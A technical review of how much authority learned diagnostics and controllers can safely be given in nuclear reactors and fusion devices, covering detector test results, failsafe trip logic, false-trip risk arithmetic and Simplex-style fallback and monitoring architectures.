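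One approach is to estimate how reliable each prediction is. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*, a journal article on plant instrumentation, uses kernel density estimation, which estimates how much data lies near a given point. A prediction is less trustworthy if few training examples resemble the current measurements. But even with plenty of similar examples from a simulator, a prediction can be wrong if the simulator misrepresents the plant under those conditions.

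Newer models still depend on chosen scenarios. According to *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), most recent deep-learning models of accident progression forecast plant measurements for specific accidents. A model could forecast one kind of pipe break very accurately and still be of little use when operators do not know which accident is happening.

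### From a simulator to a real plant

Results on a simulator can also fail to carry over to real equipment. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels. Blakely used the same method to add disturbances imitating cyberattacks to both datasets. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of healthy samples, or about three a day at one sample every 30 seconds.

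Blakely grouped the detectors into families. The classical family includes principal component analysis, which learns how measurements normally vary together. The neural family consists of an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next measurements. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at the second of four severity levels.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
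|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Increasingly noisy sensors | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real loop, the best neural result for any of the nine disturbances was 12%, while a classical detector reached 100% on seven of them. Blakely used the same settings for both processes, so engineers might get better results by tuning the neural detectors to the loop. But engineers could not assume from the simulator results that the detectors would work on the real loop.

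The failure to detect replayed readings contrasts with the results at PUR-1, where the false signals showed a shutdown that contradicted other measurements. When a plant is running steadily, old readings look much like current ones, so replayed readings are hard to detect.

Blakely also tested a simple alarm that went off when a sensor's reading left its normal range. It gave no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the first three levels of severity and 11% at the fourth. Learned detectors can therefore catch many faults that fixed limits miss while readings stay within their normal range. But no single method was enough. A detector based on how quickly readings change could not detect a constant error, and it gave a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a healthy one.

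The rate of three false alarms a day applies to a very quiet plant. About 96% of the segments in the loop's record were steady operation, and none were startup, shutdown or trouble. The test period also lay within the training period, so Blakely set the detectors' thresholds on healthy data they had already been trained on. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better than classical ones at plants where conditions change often, but the record contained too few changes to test this. More measured data may come from research reactors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), for example, applies anomaly detection to measurements from SAFARI-1 in South Africa.

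### Protecting the wall of the WEST tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion experiments. In WEST, a tokamak in southern France, water cools the parts that face the plasma. A part that overheats can be damaged and may leak water into the machine. *WEST Advanced Wall Protection Achievements Toward Long Pulse Operation* (Mitteau, Aumeunier and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned detectors now help prevent this during experiments.

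The older protection system uses infrared cameras to measure temperatures in chosen regions of the wall. When a region enters a band just below its temperature limit, the control system reduces the heating power. If the temperature passes the limit, a hard-wired connection shuts the plasma down gently. During WEST's record discharge of 1337 seconds, some cooling pipes entered this band early, but the control system kept them below the limit.

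These temperatures depend on the surface's assumed emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal black surface. The camera measures infrared radiation, and the same measurement that gives 454°C for a black surface gives 508°C at an emissivity of 0.7 and 1026°C at 0.1. WEST's staff assume a constant emissivity for each component and usually revise it once a year. A reflection or a hot flake of material crossing a region can also cause a false alarm, and the resulting cut in power can make the plasma unstable and shorten the discharge.

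The newer processes therefore look at the shape and timing of an event or combine the images with other measurements.

| Process | When it runs | Result or action | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc detector | Real time | Reduces power to a heating antenna | Detected all 11 arcs |
| Thermal event detector | Real time | Locates and classifies hot areas | Found 68% of events; 77% of detections correct |
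| Heat-flux estimate, from a physical model | Real time | Supplies a value to the control system | Within about a factor of two |
| Strike-line descriptor | After the thermal event detector | Marks abnormal heating patterns for staff | Mostly within one pixel on two real patterns |
| Flying-debris detector | After the discharge | Suggests events for staff to check | 78%, averaged over frames with and without debris |
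| Runaway-electron detector | Prototype | None yet | None yet |
| Language model | Minutes after the discharge | Writes an assessment for staff | 30% of answers wrong |

Of the learned detectors, the arc detector has the clearest direct effect on the machine. When it detects an electrical arc on an antenna that heats the plasma with radio waves, the plasma control system automatically cuts the antenna's power. The detector processes 50 images a second, so its delay is about 20 milliseconds. It is unclear whether this is fast enough, because nobody has measured how quickly an arc damages the antenna. WEST's specialists still consider the detector their most reliable one for arcs.

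WEST's learned arc detector uses a threshold that gives more weight to avoiding false detections than to finding every arc, because an unnecessary power cut can disrupt the plasma. A reactor's two-out-of-four vote has the opposite bias. WEST's choice is easier to justify because the temperature limits and the hard-wired shutdown remain in place. Mitteau and colleagues describe no way for a learned detector to block that shutdown.

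The detector found all 11 arcs in the test, but with so few arcs, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate m is about 24% (from (1 − m)¹¹ = 0.05). It missed one of the 33 frames with arcs, and its published scores imply three false detections among the 5925 frames without them. At 50 frames a second, that rate would produce about 90 false detections an hour. The rate in ordinary operation may be very different, because the developers favoured frames close to arcs when they prepared the data.

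Results for the whole protection system are easier to interpret than an error rate per image. In about 13 hours of plasma during 2024 and 2025, 15.6% of discharges entered the range in which the system acts automatically. Only one good discharge out of 1389 was lost to a malfunction of the wall monitoring, when the automatic feedback failed and the hard-wired system ended the plasma. This is roughly one unnecessary shutdown per 13 hours of plasma. The complete system was available for 94.1% of discharges in the first campaign and 98.4% in the later ones. WEST can also operate with some protective functions missing, which amounts to bypassing them.

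No critical overheating of the wall occurred in those 13 hours. By the formula for zero events, the true rate could still be as high as about one every four hours. The effect of the learned detectors also cannot be separated from that of the temperature limits and careful planning. Mitteau and colleagues say only that the wall protection as a whole plausibly contributed to the long discharges.

### Predicting plasma disruptions

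A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma's confinement, which can damage a tokamak through heat and strong magnetic forces. Disruptions are severe but fairly common in experiments, so researchers can test predictors on many real ones. They have no comparable set of real serious accidents for testing reactor diagnostics.

Some predictors already act on the machine. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a complete system for a Chinese device that takes measurements, predicts disruptions and sends the command to start mitigation. It is designed to respond within milliseconds. The paper also reviews earlier predictors. A learned classifier at the Joint European Torus in England achieved a high success rate with few false alarms in real-time use. At J-TEXT, another Chinese tokamak, a neural network predicts disruptions caused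 by too dense a plasma, with an average warning time of about 40 milliseconds, and immediately closes the valve that adds gas.

An average warning time does not show how many warnings came too late. If a valve or other device needs 20 milliseconds to take effect, a 10-millisecond warning is too late for protection and amounts to a missed event, even if a test counts it as a correct prediction. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) treats disruption prediction as early event prediction, which medical researchers also use to predict circulatory failure in intensive care.

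Counting a predictor's false alarms per discharge is more meaningful than counting them per sample, but the result still depends on how long a discharge lasts. A predictor that gave one false alarm per 100 ten-second discharges would average 3.6 per hour of plasma. At that rate, a discharge as long as WEST's record would have 1.3 false alarms on average. The rate would have to be about 2600 times lower for a fusion power plant to have only one false alarm in 30 days of continuous operation.

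## How much authority a learned diagnostic can be given

The effect of a diagnostic's errors depends on how its output is used. A false alarm from a plasma-disruption predictor does little harm when the predictor only writes to a log, but it can end the experiment if the predictor operates a valve. The same is true in a reactor, where engineers can connect a given model in at least seven ways, from a program that staff run on last month's data to a signal that can block a trip.

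### From offline analysis to a veto

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a British safety consultancy for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK regulator, divides nuclear uses of AI into four levels of autonomy:

- Information: the system supplies data or findings, and operators interpret them.
- Advice: the system suggests an action, which a person has to accept before anything happens.
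- Limited control: the system takes simple actions without authorisation, such as moving one actuator or changing a parameter within a preset limit.
- Full autonomy: the system plans sequences of actions that affect several connected systems, with little oversight.

The table applies these definitions to the seven positions.

| Position | What the plant does with the output | Level |
|---|---|---|
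| Offline analysis | Staff study results from stored data | Information or advice |
| Information to operators | Operators see an estimate or an alarm | Information |
| Advice | Operators see a suggested action | Advice |
| Added trip signal | The reactor trips | Limited control |
| Setpoint adjustment | The trip point moves | Limited control |
| Sensor exclusion | A channel leaves the vote | Limited control |
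| Veto | A trip that another signal demands does not happen | Limited control |

Offline analysis can count as advice even though the model never processes live data. Adelard classifies predictive maintenance and AI-assisted design as advisory because people act on the results.

Four very different positions all count as limited control, because the levels measure how much the software can do without a person, not whether its action moves the plant towards the safe state or away from it. A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the risk of limited control as medium, which would apply equally to an added trip and a veto. The route map also has a second scale that does separate the two, based on how badly a failure affects safety functions and how easily someone would notice it. An unnecessary trip is obvious at once, whereas a tendency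 to block real trips can stay hidden until the plant needs one.

None of the seven positions requires full autonomy. NAMAC, which recommended pump speeds in a simulated sodium-cooled reactor, only gave advice. Connecting it directly to the pump would have given it limited control. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for systems up to the level of limited control before attempting full autonomy. If nobody can tell in advance whether a planned sequence of actions is correct, a monitor can respond only once the plant has reached an unsafe condition.

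### What plants use now

Commercial reactors have used learned models for offline analysis for several years. Blue Wave AI Labs deployed machine-learning tools at two plants run by the utility Constellation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). Nuclear Engineering International describes the tools, used at Peach Bottom and Limerick, as support for designing fuel reloads and managing the operating cycle. Engineers can check a reload plan before any fuel goes into the core. Research on SAFARI-1 in South Africa has a similar purpose. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* explains that monitoring these profiles can reveal fuel in the wrong position or a measurement shifted along the core. Neither finding requires a response within seconds.

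Language models have spread quickly at the information level. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon released its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant to the whole American fleet after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools, one that answers questions using regulations and technical reports and one that finds records of earlier events. Most of the 94 American reactors have accepted an offer to use AI in their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the two main language-model products work mostly on documents and have no connection to plant operations, so they are not diagnostics in the sense used here.

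Advice on live faults is still mostly a research subject. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined PRO-AID, a diagnostic program, with generative AI so that operators can understand a diagnosis more quickly. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant by the end of 2026. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, lists condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as the classic uses of machine learning, but describes the move from research to operation as unfinished.

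Regulators have begun to practise assessing such systems. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an NEA project that worked through a mock safety case for AI in real-time plant monitoring. A safety case is the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. ONR (2026) completed a seven-month trial with industry on computer vision and data classification.

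Apparently no commercial reactor lets a learned diagnostic trip it, move a trip setpoint, exclude a sensor or block a trip. The nearest equivalents are in fusion research, where WEST's arc detector cuts the power to a heating antenna. Adelard places the British nuclear industry early in the first of the route map's three phases, which involves finding out what is missing and takes a year or two. The first systems with AI components would enter low-integrity uses in the second phase and critical uses in the third, which could take up to ten years.

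Interest in giving AI more authority is growing. In January 2025, the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reported a specialist's view that the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors. Eighteen months later, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) described a partnership with the Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Purdue engineers adjusted their reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Automatic power control does not need a learned model, but a model could later control power in the same way.

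### A test for failsafe priority

Let P be the trip signal from the conventional protection system, M the signal from the learned diagnostic and Z the signal that reaches the trip breakers. For P and Z, 1 means trip and 0 means no trip. Failsafe priority is preserved only if Z = 1 whenever P = 1, for every value of M. In symbols,

Z ≥ P

M = 1 means that the diagnostic has detected a danger when it is used to add a trip, or has classified a trip as unnecessary when it is used to veto one.

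| P | M | Added trip: P or M | Veto: P and not M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"P or M" passes, because Z is 1 in both rows where P is 1. "P and not M" fails in the last row, where the conventional system demands a trip but the reactor keeps running.

Sixteen rules could determine Z from the two inputs, P and M. The test requires Z to be 1 whenever P is 1, which leaves four rules. One ignores M, and another trips the reactor permanently. The other two are "P or M" and "P or not M", which are the same rule with the meaning of M reversed. Therefore, the only useful way to combine a single yes-or-no signal from a model with the conventional trip is to use the signal as an additional trip.

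In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, whether a diagnostic can add a trip or veto one can depend on the position of a single contact. If the diagnostic controls a contact in series with the conventional ones, opening it cuts the current to the breaker coil and trips the reactor. If the contact is in parallel with them, closing it keeps the current flowing after the conventional contacts have opened and blocks the trip. A contact that welds shut therefore disables the conventional trip if it is in parallel, but not if it is in series.

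The test covers only the logic, so its result does not depend on the model's accuracy. A technician can try all four combinations of P and M, and the result remains valid after the developers retrain the model, provided they do not change the logic. This is useful because, as Adelard notes, retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to what the developers changed, so they have to repeat far more testing than they would for ordinary software.

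P must be the signal that the conventional system would give without the diagnostic. If a model removes a sensor from the vote, it changes P before the final logic, and a check of that logic alone would not detect the problem. "Every value of M" must also include late, frozen and missing values. A circuit that waits for the diagnostic's output before passing on a trip fails the test, even if that output always permits the trip.

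### Setpoints that move in one direction

A learned setpoint passes the test only if it can move in the safe direction alone. For a trip on high pressure, let x be the measured pressure, L the fixed setpoint and L_M the setpoint that the model proposes. The channel should trip when

x ≥ min(L, L_M)

With the high-pressure trip limit L at 2385 psig, a proposal of 2360 from the model lowers the trip point, but a proposal of 2500 has no effect because the channel uses the lower of the two values. For the low-pressure trip at 1865 psig, the safe direction is up, so the channel should use the higher value. In both cases, a simple device outside the model has to make the comparison. Pressure is above the lower of two limits exactly when it is above at least one of them, so letting the model move the setpoint only in the safe direction is equivalent to adding a second trip.

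The model also needs a limit in the safe direction, because a setpoint too close to normal pressure would cause constant trips. The pressuriser's relief valves open at 2335 psig, so a high-pressure setpoint below that would trip the reactor before the valves opened. Noise could also cause trips. Adelard warns that small changes in a model's inputs can make its output jump or oscillate. If the setpoint drops below the actual pressure in two channels at once, even for a moment, the reactor trips.

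Passing the test does not show that a model is useful, since a random number generator connected through the same comparison would also pass. Adelard likewise says that the owner of any AI whose outputs have safe bounds still has to show that it does better than conventional equipment. The test also applies only when the safe direction is known, so it can't be used to decide what to do with a valve like the one in the auxiliary feedwater line.

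### What a veto costs

A veto is attractive because false trips are expensive and put the plant through an unnecessary shutdown. But suppose that the conventional system misses a fraction u of real demands, and that the veto wrongly blocks a fraction v of the rest. Then

P(missed trip) = u + (1 − u)v

With u = 1 in 10,000 and v = 1%, the result is about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times u. The table compares this veto with an added trip signal that misses 20% of real demands.

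| Arrangement | Missed trips per million demands |
|---|---|
| Conventional system alone | 100 |
| With a veto that is wrong in 1% of real demands | about 10,100 |
| With an added signal whose misses are independent | 20 |
| With an added signal that misses the same events | 100 |

A learned diagnostic that can veto a trip makes missed trips a hundred times as likely, even if it is right 99% of the time. One that instead adds a trip signal may cut missed trips to a fifth, even if it is right only 80% of the time.

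The veto would also prevent some harm. The NRC's analysis of the false actuation at Millstone 3 put the probability of core damage after an ordinary trip at about 1.9 in a million. If a plant has one false trip a year, a veto that prevents 90% of them reduces the probability of core damage by about 1.7 in a million a year. Suppose the plant also has one real demand every two years, and one missed trip in ten damages the core, since operators may still shut the reactor down by hand. The veto then adds about 500 in a million a year, nearly 300 times the reduction. Even if only one missed trip in a thousand damaged the core, the veto would add about three times as much risk as it removed.

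A better model would narrow the gap, but its developers would struggle to prove that it was good enough. To add no more than 10% to the missed trips, the veto could be wrong in at most 1 real demand in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 real demands without a wrong veto. For comparison, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes a model that detects falsified reactor signals, developed with recordings of 24 trips, 20 for training and 4 for validation. Earlier training on long records of ordinary operation had not prepared the model for the rapid changes during a trip. Simulations can supply many more cases, but only of events that engineers have thought to simulate.

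Designers could require two separately developed models to agree before blocking a trip. If each is wrong in 1% of real demands and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 demand in 10,000. For a trip system that already misses 1 demand in 10,000, this doubles the missed trips. If a tenth of each model's errors have a cause that also makes the other wrong, the system misses about twelve times as many trips as it would without the models.

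Plants already use some vetoes, such as the interlock that lets operators block safety injection at low pressure. Its condition is a single measured pressure that technicians can test, so engineers can treat the whole interlock as part of P. A learned diagnostic can also help prevent false trips without a veto. If it finds a drifting channel early, technicians can repair the channel before it contributes to a false trip.

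### The argument that an added trip can do no harm

Since a learned diagnostic connected through "P or M" can't prevent a trip, it is tempting to conclude that it can't make the plant less safe. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The diagnostic can add trips but cannot prevent any.
2. A trip is always safe.
3. False trips are rare.
4. Nobody changes the conventional system because the new signal exists.
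5. Nobody bypasses a signal that cries wolf.
6. Therefore, adding the diagnostic can do no harm.

Engineers can establish the opening premise by checking the logic and the independence of the two systems. If the premise holds, an added trip can also use a model that covers only some faults. Most earlier AI applications for nuclear plants suited only particular scenarios, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2025). A model trained on pump faults can't usefully assess a pipe break. This would be dangerous if the model could veto a trip, but if it can only add one, the conventional system still responds to the break. The other premises are about the plant and the people who run it, so checking the logic can't establish them.

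### Whether a trip is always safe

Tripping a reactor creates an immediate need to remove decay heat, so even an ordinary trip carries the small risk that the NRC estimated for Millstone 3. A trip also cools metal components quickly. Designers of Westinghouse plants typically allowed for about 400 trips from full power over 40 years, and a plant that tripped 32 times a year would reach that number in 12 or 13 years. If several reactors ran the same model, a bad update or an unfamiliar grid disturbance could trip them together. The sudden loss of their output might then threaten the off-site power that their cooling pumps need.

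The premise that a false start is tolerable can be false for protective actions other than a reactor trip. "P or M" would also pass the test if M started safety injection, but injecting water into an intact cooling circuit can cause a loss of coolant. Designers therefore have to examine each function separately and let a learned signal start only those for which a false start is tolerable.

The best reply for the reactor itself is to let the diagnostic start a slower controlled shutdown instead of a trip. Many pressurised-water reactors can change power by up to 5% a minute, so they could drop from full power to a very low level in about 20 minutes. The turbine keeps taking steam and the normal feedwater pumps keep running, which avoids much of the disturbance of a trip. Operators can also cancel the shutdown if they find the diagnosis was wrong. Cancelling M does not affect P, so the arrangement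 still passes the test. The conventional system still trips the reactor if conditions get worse.

A controlled shutdown suits a slowly developing fault, such as a small leak or a worn pump bearing, where a learned diagnostic is most likely to give early warning. But it cannot replace a trip that fails in a fast accident. An owner who wants the diagnostic as a backup for such accidents has to connect it to the trip breakers and accept the consequences of its false alarms.

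### Whether false trips are rare

A detector that runs once a second, with a false-positive rate of one in a million per run, would cause about 32 false trips a year if each false positive tripped the reactor separately. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 1.9 in a million per trip, so the false trips would add about 60 in a million a year to that probability.

An added trip signal can never cause a missed trip, but it can still increase the total risk if its false trips add more risk than it removes. If the signal misses 20% of real demands, independently of the conventional system, and there is one real demand every two years, it prevents 0.00004 missed trips a year. If one missed trip in ten damages the core, the signal removes a risk of about 4 in a million a year, one-fifteenth of what the false trips add. To break even, the detector could cause no more than about two false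 trips a year, or about one if half of the conventional system's misses had a cause that also misled the detector. These figures depend heavily on the assumed demand rate and on the risk of a trip at one plant.

A persistence requirement can reduce false trips considerably. The diagnostic then trips the reactor only if it has detected a danger continuously for a set time. If false positives in successive seconds were independent, requiring even two in a row would practically eliminate false trips. But successive readings are similar, so a mistake tends to last. Suppose that after each false positive there is a 90% chance of another in the next second. The 32 false seconds a year then form about three episodes with an average length of 10 seconds, and the number of episodes that last at least k seconds is

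N(k) ≈ 3.2 × 0.9^(k − 1)

| Required persistence | False trips a year |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.2 |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 0.15 |
| 60 seconds | 0.006 |

The disadvantage is delay. If pressure rises by 5 psi a second from its normal value of 2235 psig, it reaches the conventional trip setpoint in 30 seconds, so a diagnostic that has to wait 30 seconds gives no advance warning. The delay must apply only to M, because the arrangement would fail the test if designers also delayed P.

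Persistence also does little against mistakes that last for hours, such as mistaking one plant's normal heater settings for a fault. Voting between different models may help with these. Suppose three models with different inputs each have three false episodes a year, and the reactor trips when any two signal a fault at the same time. If their errors are independent, two false episodes would almost never overlap. But if a tenth of the episodes have a cause that misleads all three models, the plant would have about 0.3 false trips a year. Voting can also reduce misses. If each model independently misses 20% of real demands, the group misses about 10%.

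Before connecting the diagnostic, the owner can run it without any authority and count how often it would have tripped the reactor. It would have to run for about 30 reactor-years without a false trip to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes at most one in ten years. Ten similar plants could collect that record in three years, but the result would apply only to those plants and the model versions they ran.

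### Whether the conventional system stays the same

The owner could use a new trip signal to justify relaxing the old ones. Staff might test the conventional channels less often, leave a faulty one out of service for longer or raise a setpoint to gain operating margin. All of these changes make P less reliable, even though the "P or M" logic stays the same.

Testing less often has a calculable effect. If hidden faults occur in a channel at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of T, the channel is unable to respond for an average fraction of time of about

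λT / 2

If most of the conventional system's missed trips come from shared faults that only a test reveals, doubling the interval between tests doubles the missed trips, from 100 to 200 per million demands. An added signal that independently misses 20% of demands would reduce this to 40 per million. But if the added signal missed the same demands as the conventional system, the total would stay at 200, twice the original number. To make up for the less frequent tests, the new signal would have to detect at least half of the demands that the conventional system misses.

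Nobody could measure that share in operation. If a plant has one real demand every two years and its system misses 1 in 10,000, it would have a miss once in 20,000 years on average. The owner would have to rely on simulated faults and on arguments about what the two systems have in common.

The best reply is to give the diagnostic no credit. The owner would justify the conventional system's setpoints, test intervals and limits on bypasses as if the diagnostic did not exist, and the regulator could make this a condition of the licence. Any benefit from the diagnostic would then be extra protection. Owners may resist, because much of the diagnostic's commercial appeal could come from reducing work on the conventional system.

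The order can easily reverse, as one application in Adelard's route map shows. Among the uses that the rest of the plant can keep within acceptable bounds, the route map lists an AI trip function with "a conventional system or operator intervention backup". If the backup is a complete conventional trip system, the logic is still "P or M", although calling it a backup may encourage people to treat it as less important. If the backup is only an operator, there is no automatic P, so the learned model has become the protection system and the argument for an added trip no longer applies.

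### Whether people bypass a signal that cries wolf

With 32 false trips a year and one real demand every two years, nearly 99% of the diagnostic's trip signals would be false, and staff would have good reasons to bypass it. Adelard notes that operators may come to ignore a sensor with many false positives even when it is right. The route map adds that frequent false positives can stress operators and other plant systems even if the AI has no safety function.

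Bypassing only M returns the plant to its conventional protection, which seems harmless. But it is harmless only if nobody has weakened that protection in the meantime. Suppose that the owner has doubled the test interval, so that the conventional system misses 200 demands per million, and that the added signal misses 20% of demands independently when it is in service. If b is the fraction of time for which staff bypass it, the number of missed trips per million demands is

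200 × (b + 0.2(1 − b))

With no bypasses the result is 40. If staff bypass the signal 30% of the time it is 88, only slightly better than the original 100, and at 50% it is worse, at 120. Staff are also most likely to bypass the signal when the plant is in an unusual condition, because a learned model gives the most false alarms then. If real demands are also more common at such times, the average understates the loss.

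A bypass can also remove more than the learned signal. If one switch controls both M and a conventional channel, or if technicians disconnect a shared cable to stop the false trips, the bypass weakens P. The learned signal therefore needs its own bypass, which leaves every conventional channel in the vote and gives a continuous indication in the control room. If staff use it often, the owner can withdraw the signal's authority to trip the reactor and keep the diagnostic for information only. The plant then keeps all the protection it had before the signal was added, provided the owner never used the signal to justify changing the conventional system.

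## Limits, monitors and fallback around a learned component

A learned controller, a model that helps to run the plant, has to open and close valves and raise and lower power. Designers therefore can't make it safe by allowing only actions that move the plant towards the safe state, as they can with a learned trip signal. They can instead surround it with simpler equipment that limits its outputs, monitors for problems and takes over when necessary, while the underlying protection system stays unchanged.

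### When every possible output is safe

If a plant is safe for every output a component could produce, nobody has to show that any particular output is correct. Adelard describes three ways to limit the output. The output format may allow only a fixed set of values, conventional software may cap the output, or a physical stop may keep a valve from opening too far.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) mentions a learned controller in the chemical industry that kept a tank at the right level where a conventional controller could not be used. For a nuclear plant, Bye would first confine such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for its intended use. The safety claim could then rest on traditional backup systems.

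Suppose an overflow pipe near the top of a tank can carry away 10 litres a second, and a mechanical stop limits the inlet valve to 8. The tank can't spill, even if the model freezes or sends random numbers. It could still run dry, so the designers have to check that an empty tank is safe too.

Now let the same model control a second inlet valve, also limited to 8 litres a second. Either valve is safe alone, but together they can admit 16, which is 6 more than the pipe can carry. With 360 litres of space above the pipe, the tank spills after a minute. The designers could limit each valve to 5 litres a second, but the tank would then fill slowly whenever only one valve was open. Alternatively, a simple device outside the model could limit the sum of the two flows:

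q₁ + q₂ ≤ 10

Adelard accepts a model that adjusts several settings within fixed ranges only if every combination of settings is safe. For the tank, one test with both valves fully open is enough, because more flow always makes a spill more likely. If one output can either offset or worsen the effect of another, engineers have to examine many more combinations.

Limits on single commands may also fail to limit the rate of change. Suppose each command can change reactor power by at most 1%. A model that sends one command a second could then change power by 60% a minute, twelve times the 5% a minute that many pressurised-water reactors can manage. To hold the rate to r, the limit on successive commands u has to depend on the time Δt between them:

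|uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ rΔt

With r at 5% a minute and Δt at one second, each command can change power by only 0.083%. The model could still reduce power from full to zero in 20 minutes, so it also needs a permitted range, say 90 to 100%. Even within that range, it could cycle power every four minutes, or 360 times a day, and wear out valves and pumps. Preventing this requires another limit on the total change in power, up and down, in an hour.

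Each added limit reduces the model's benefit. If limits that are always safe would leave the model too restricted to be useful, designers can loosen them, provided that a simpler mechanism can still correct the model's mistakes.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha worked on this problem in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi published an early report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, in 1995, and Sha published the paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the resulting Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

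For example, a fast but unproven program can sort a list, and a slow, verified program can then sort the result again. If the fast program sorted the list correctly, the verified program has almost nothing to do. If the fast program failed, the verified program still puts the list in order, provided the fast program could not add, delete or change any items.

A list can wait while a program corrects it, but a plant keeps moving. Simplex therefore has to act before a mistake becomes irreversible. At each control step:

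1. Both controllers receive the measurements. The high-performance controller, which may be a learned model, proposes a command, and the simple controller calculates its own.
2. The switching logic works out which states the plant could reach before the next check if it used the proposed command.
3. If the simple controller could recover the plant from all of those states, the logic passes on the proposed command.
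4. Otherwise, the logic uses the simple controller's command, and keeps the simple controller in charge until the plant is well away from danger.

Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switching logic, but not the high-performance controller. Sha's paper gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

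A simple core can also be a better use of effort than several complex versions. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, explains that dividing resources among diverse versions can either raise or lower reliability. In Sha's model, the probability R that software works throughout a mission falls with its complexity C and rises with the development effort E:

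R = e^(−C/E)

With complexity C = 1 and effort E = 10, one complex program works with probability 0.905. If three teams each write a version with a third of the effort, and the system follows the majority, the probability falls to 0.833, even if the versions fail independently. If half the effort instead goes into a core one-tenth as complex, the core works with probability 0.98, and the system stays safe at least that often however badly the complex program behaves. These numbers are illustrative, and the last result holds only if the switch to the core always works.

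### Switching while recovery is still possible

The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the simple controller can keep every safety quantity within its limit, allowing for the time it needs to take over. Sha's paper finds such a region with a Lyapunov function, a number V that is calculated from the plant's state and always falls while the simple controller is in charge. If every state with V below some value c is within the plant's limits, a plant that starts with V below c stays within them under the simple controller.

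Pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit gives an easier example. Let x be the pressure when the switch acts, v the rate at which it is rising, d the delay before the simple controller takes effect, and a the rate at which that controller can then reduce v. The highest pressure is

x + vd + v² / (2a)

Suppose d is 2 seconds and a is 0.5 psi/s². To keep the pressure below the trip setpoint of 2385 psig, the switch has to act before the pressure exceeds the values in the table. The last column allows for a learned controller that keeps increasing v at 0.5 psi/s² during the delay.

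| Rate of rise when the switch acts | Latest switching pressure | If the learned controller worsens the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 psi a second | 2377 psig | 2371 psig |
| 5 psi a second | 2350 psig | 2338 psig |
| 10 psi a second | 2265 psig | 2243 psig |

Switching to the simple controller at a fixed 2350 psig would be just in time if the pressure were rising at 5 psi a second. At 10 psi a second, the pressure would be on course to reach 2470 psig, and the simple controller could not prevent a trip even if it worked perfectly. The switch therefore has to depend on the rate of rise as well as the pressure. Tighter limits on the learned controller's outputs also help, because they reduce the harm it can do during the delay, so it can operate closer to the pressure limit.

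The region shrinks if the equipment the simple controller uses is faulty. If a stuck spray valve halves a, the latest switching pressure when pressure is rising at 5 psi per second falls from 2350 to 2325 psig. The switching logic must either receive information about such faults or be designed as if they were always present.

If the switch acts too late, the protection system still trips the reactor at 2385 psig, provided that Simplex has no control over the trip. Simplex can thus reduce the number of trips, but the plant doesn't depend on it to give the safe state priority.

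### Three kinds of monitor

For many learned components, nobody can describe the recoverable region completely, so designers have to combine partial checks. Adelard divides these into monitors of the environment, the model's health and the model's behaviour.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for a learned pressure controller |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are in the intended range | Reactor power is between 90 and 100% |
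| Health | The model's internal state, for signs of uncertainty | The model's confidence score has dropped |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within fixed bounds | The model has turned on all the heaters with the sprays fully open |

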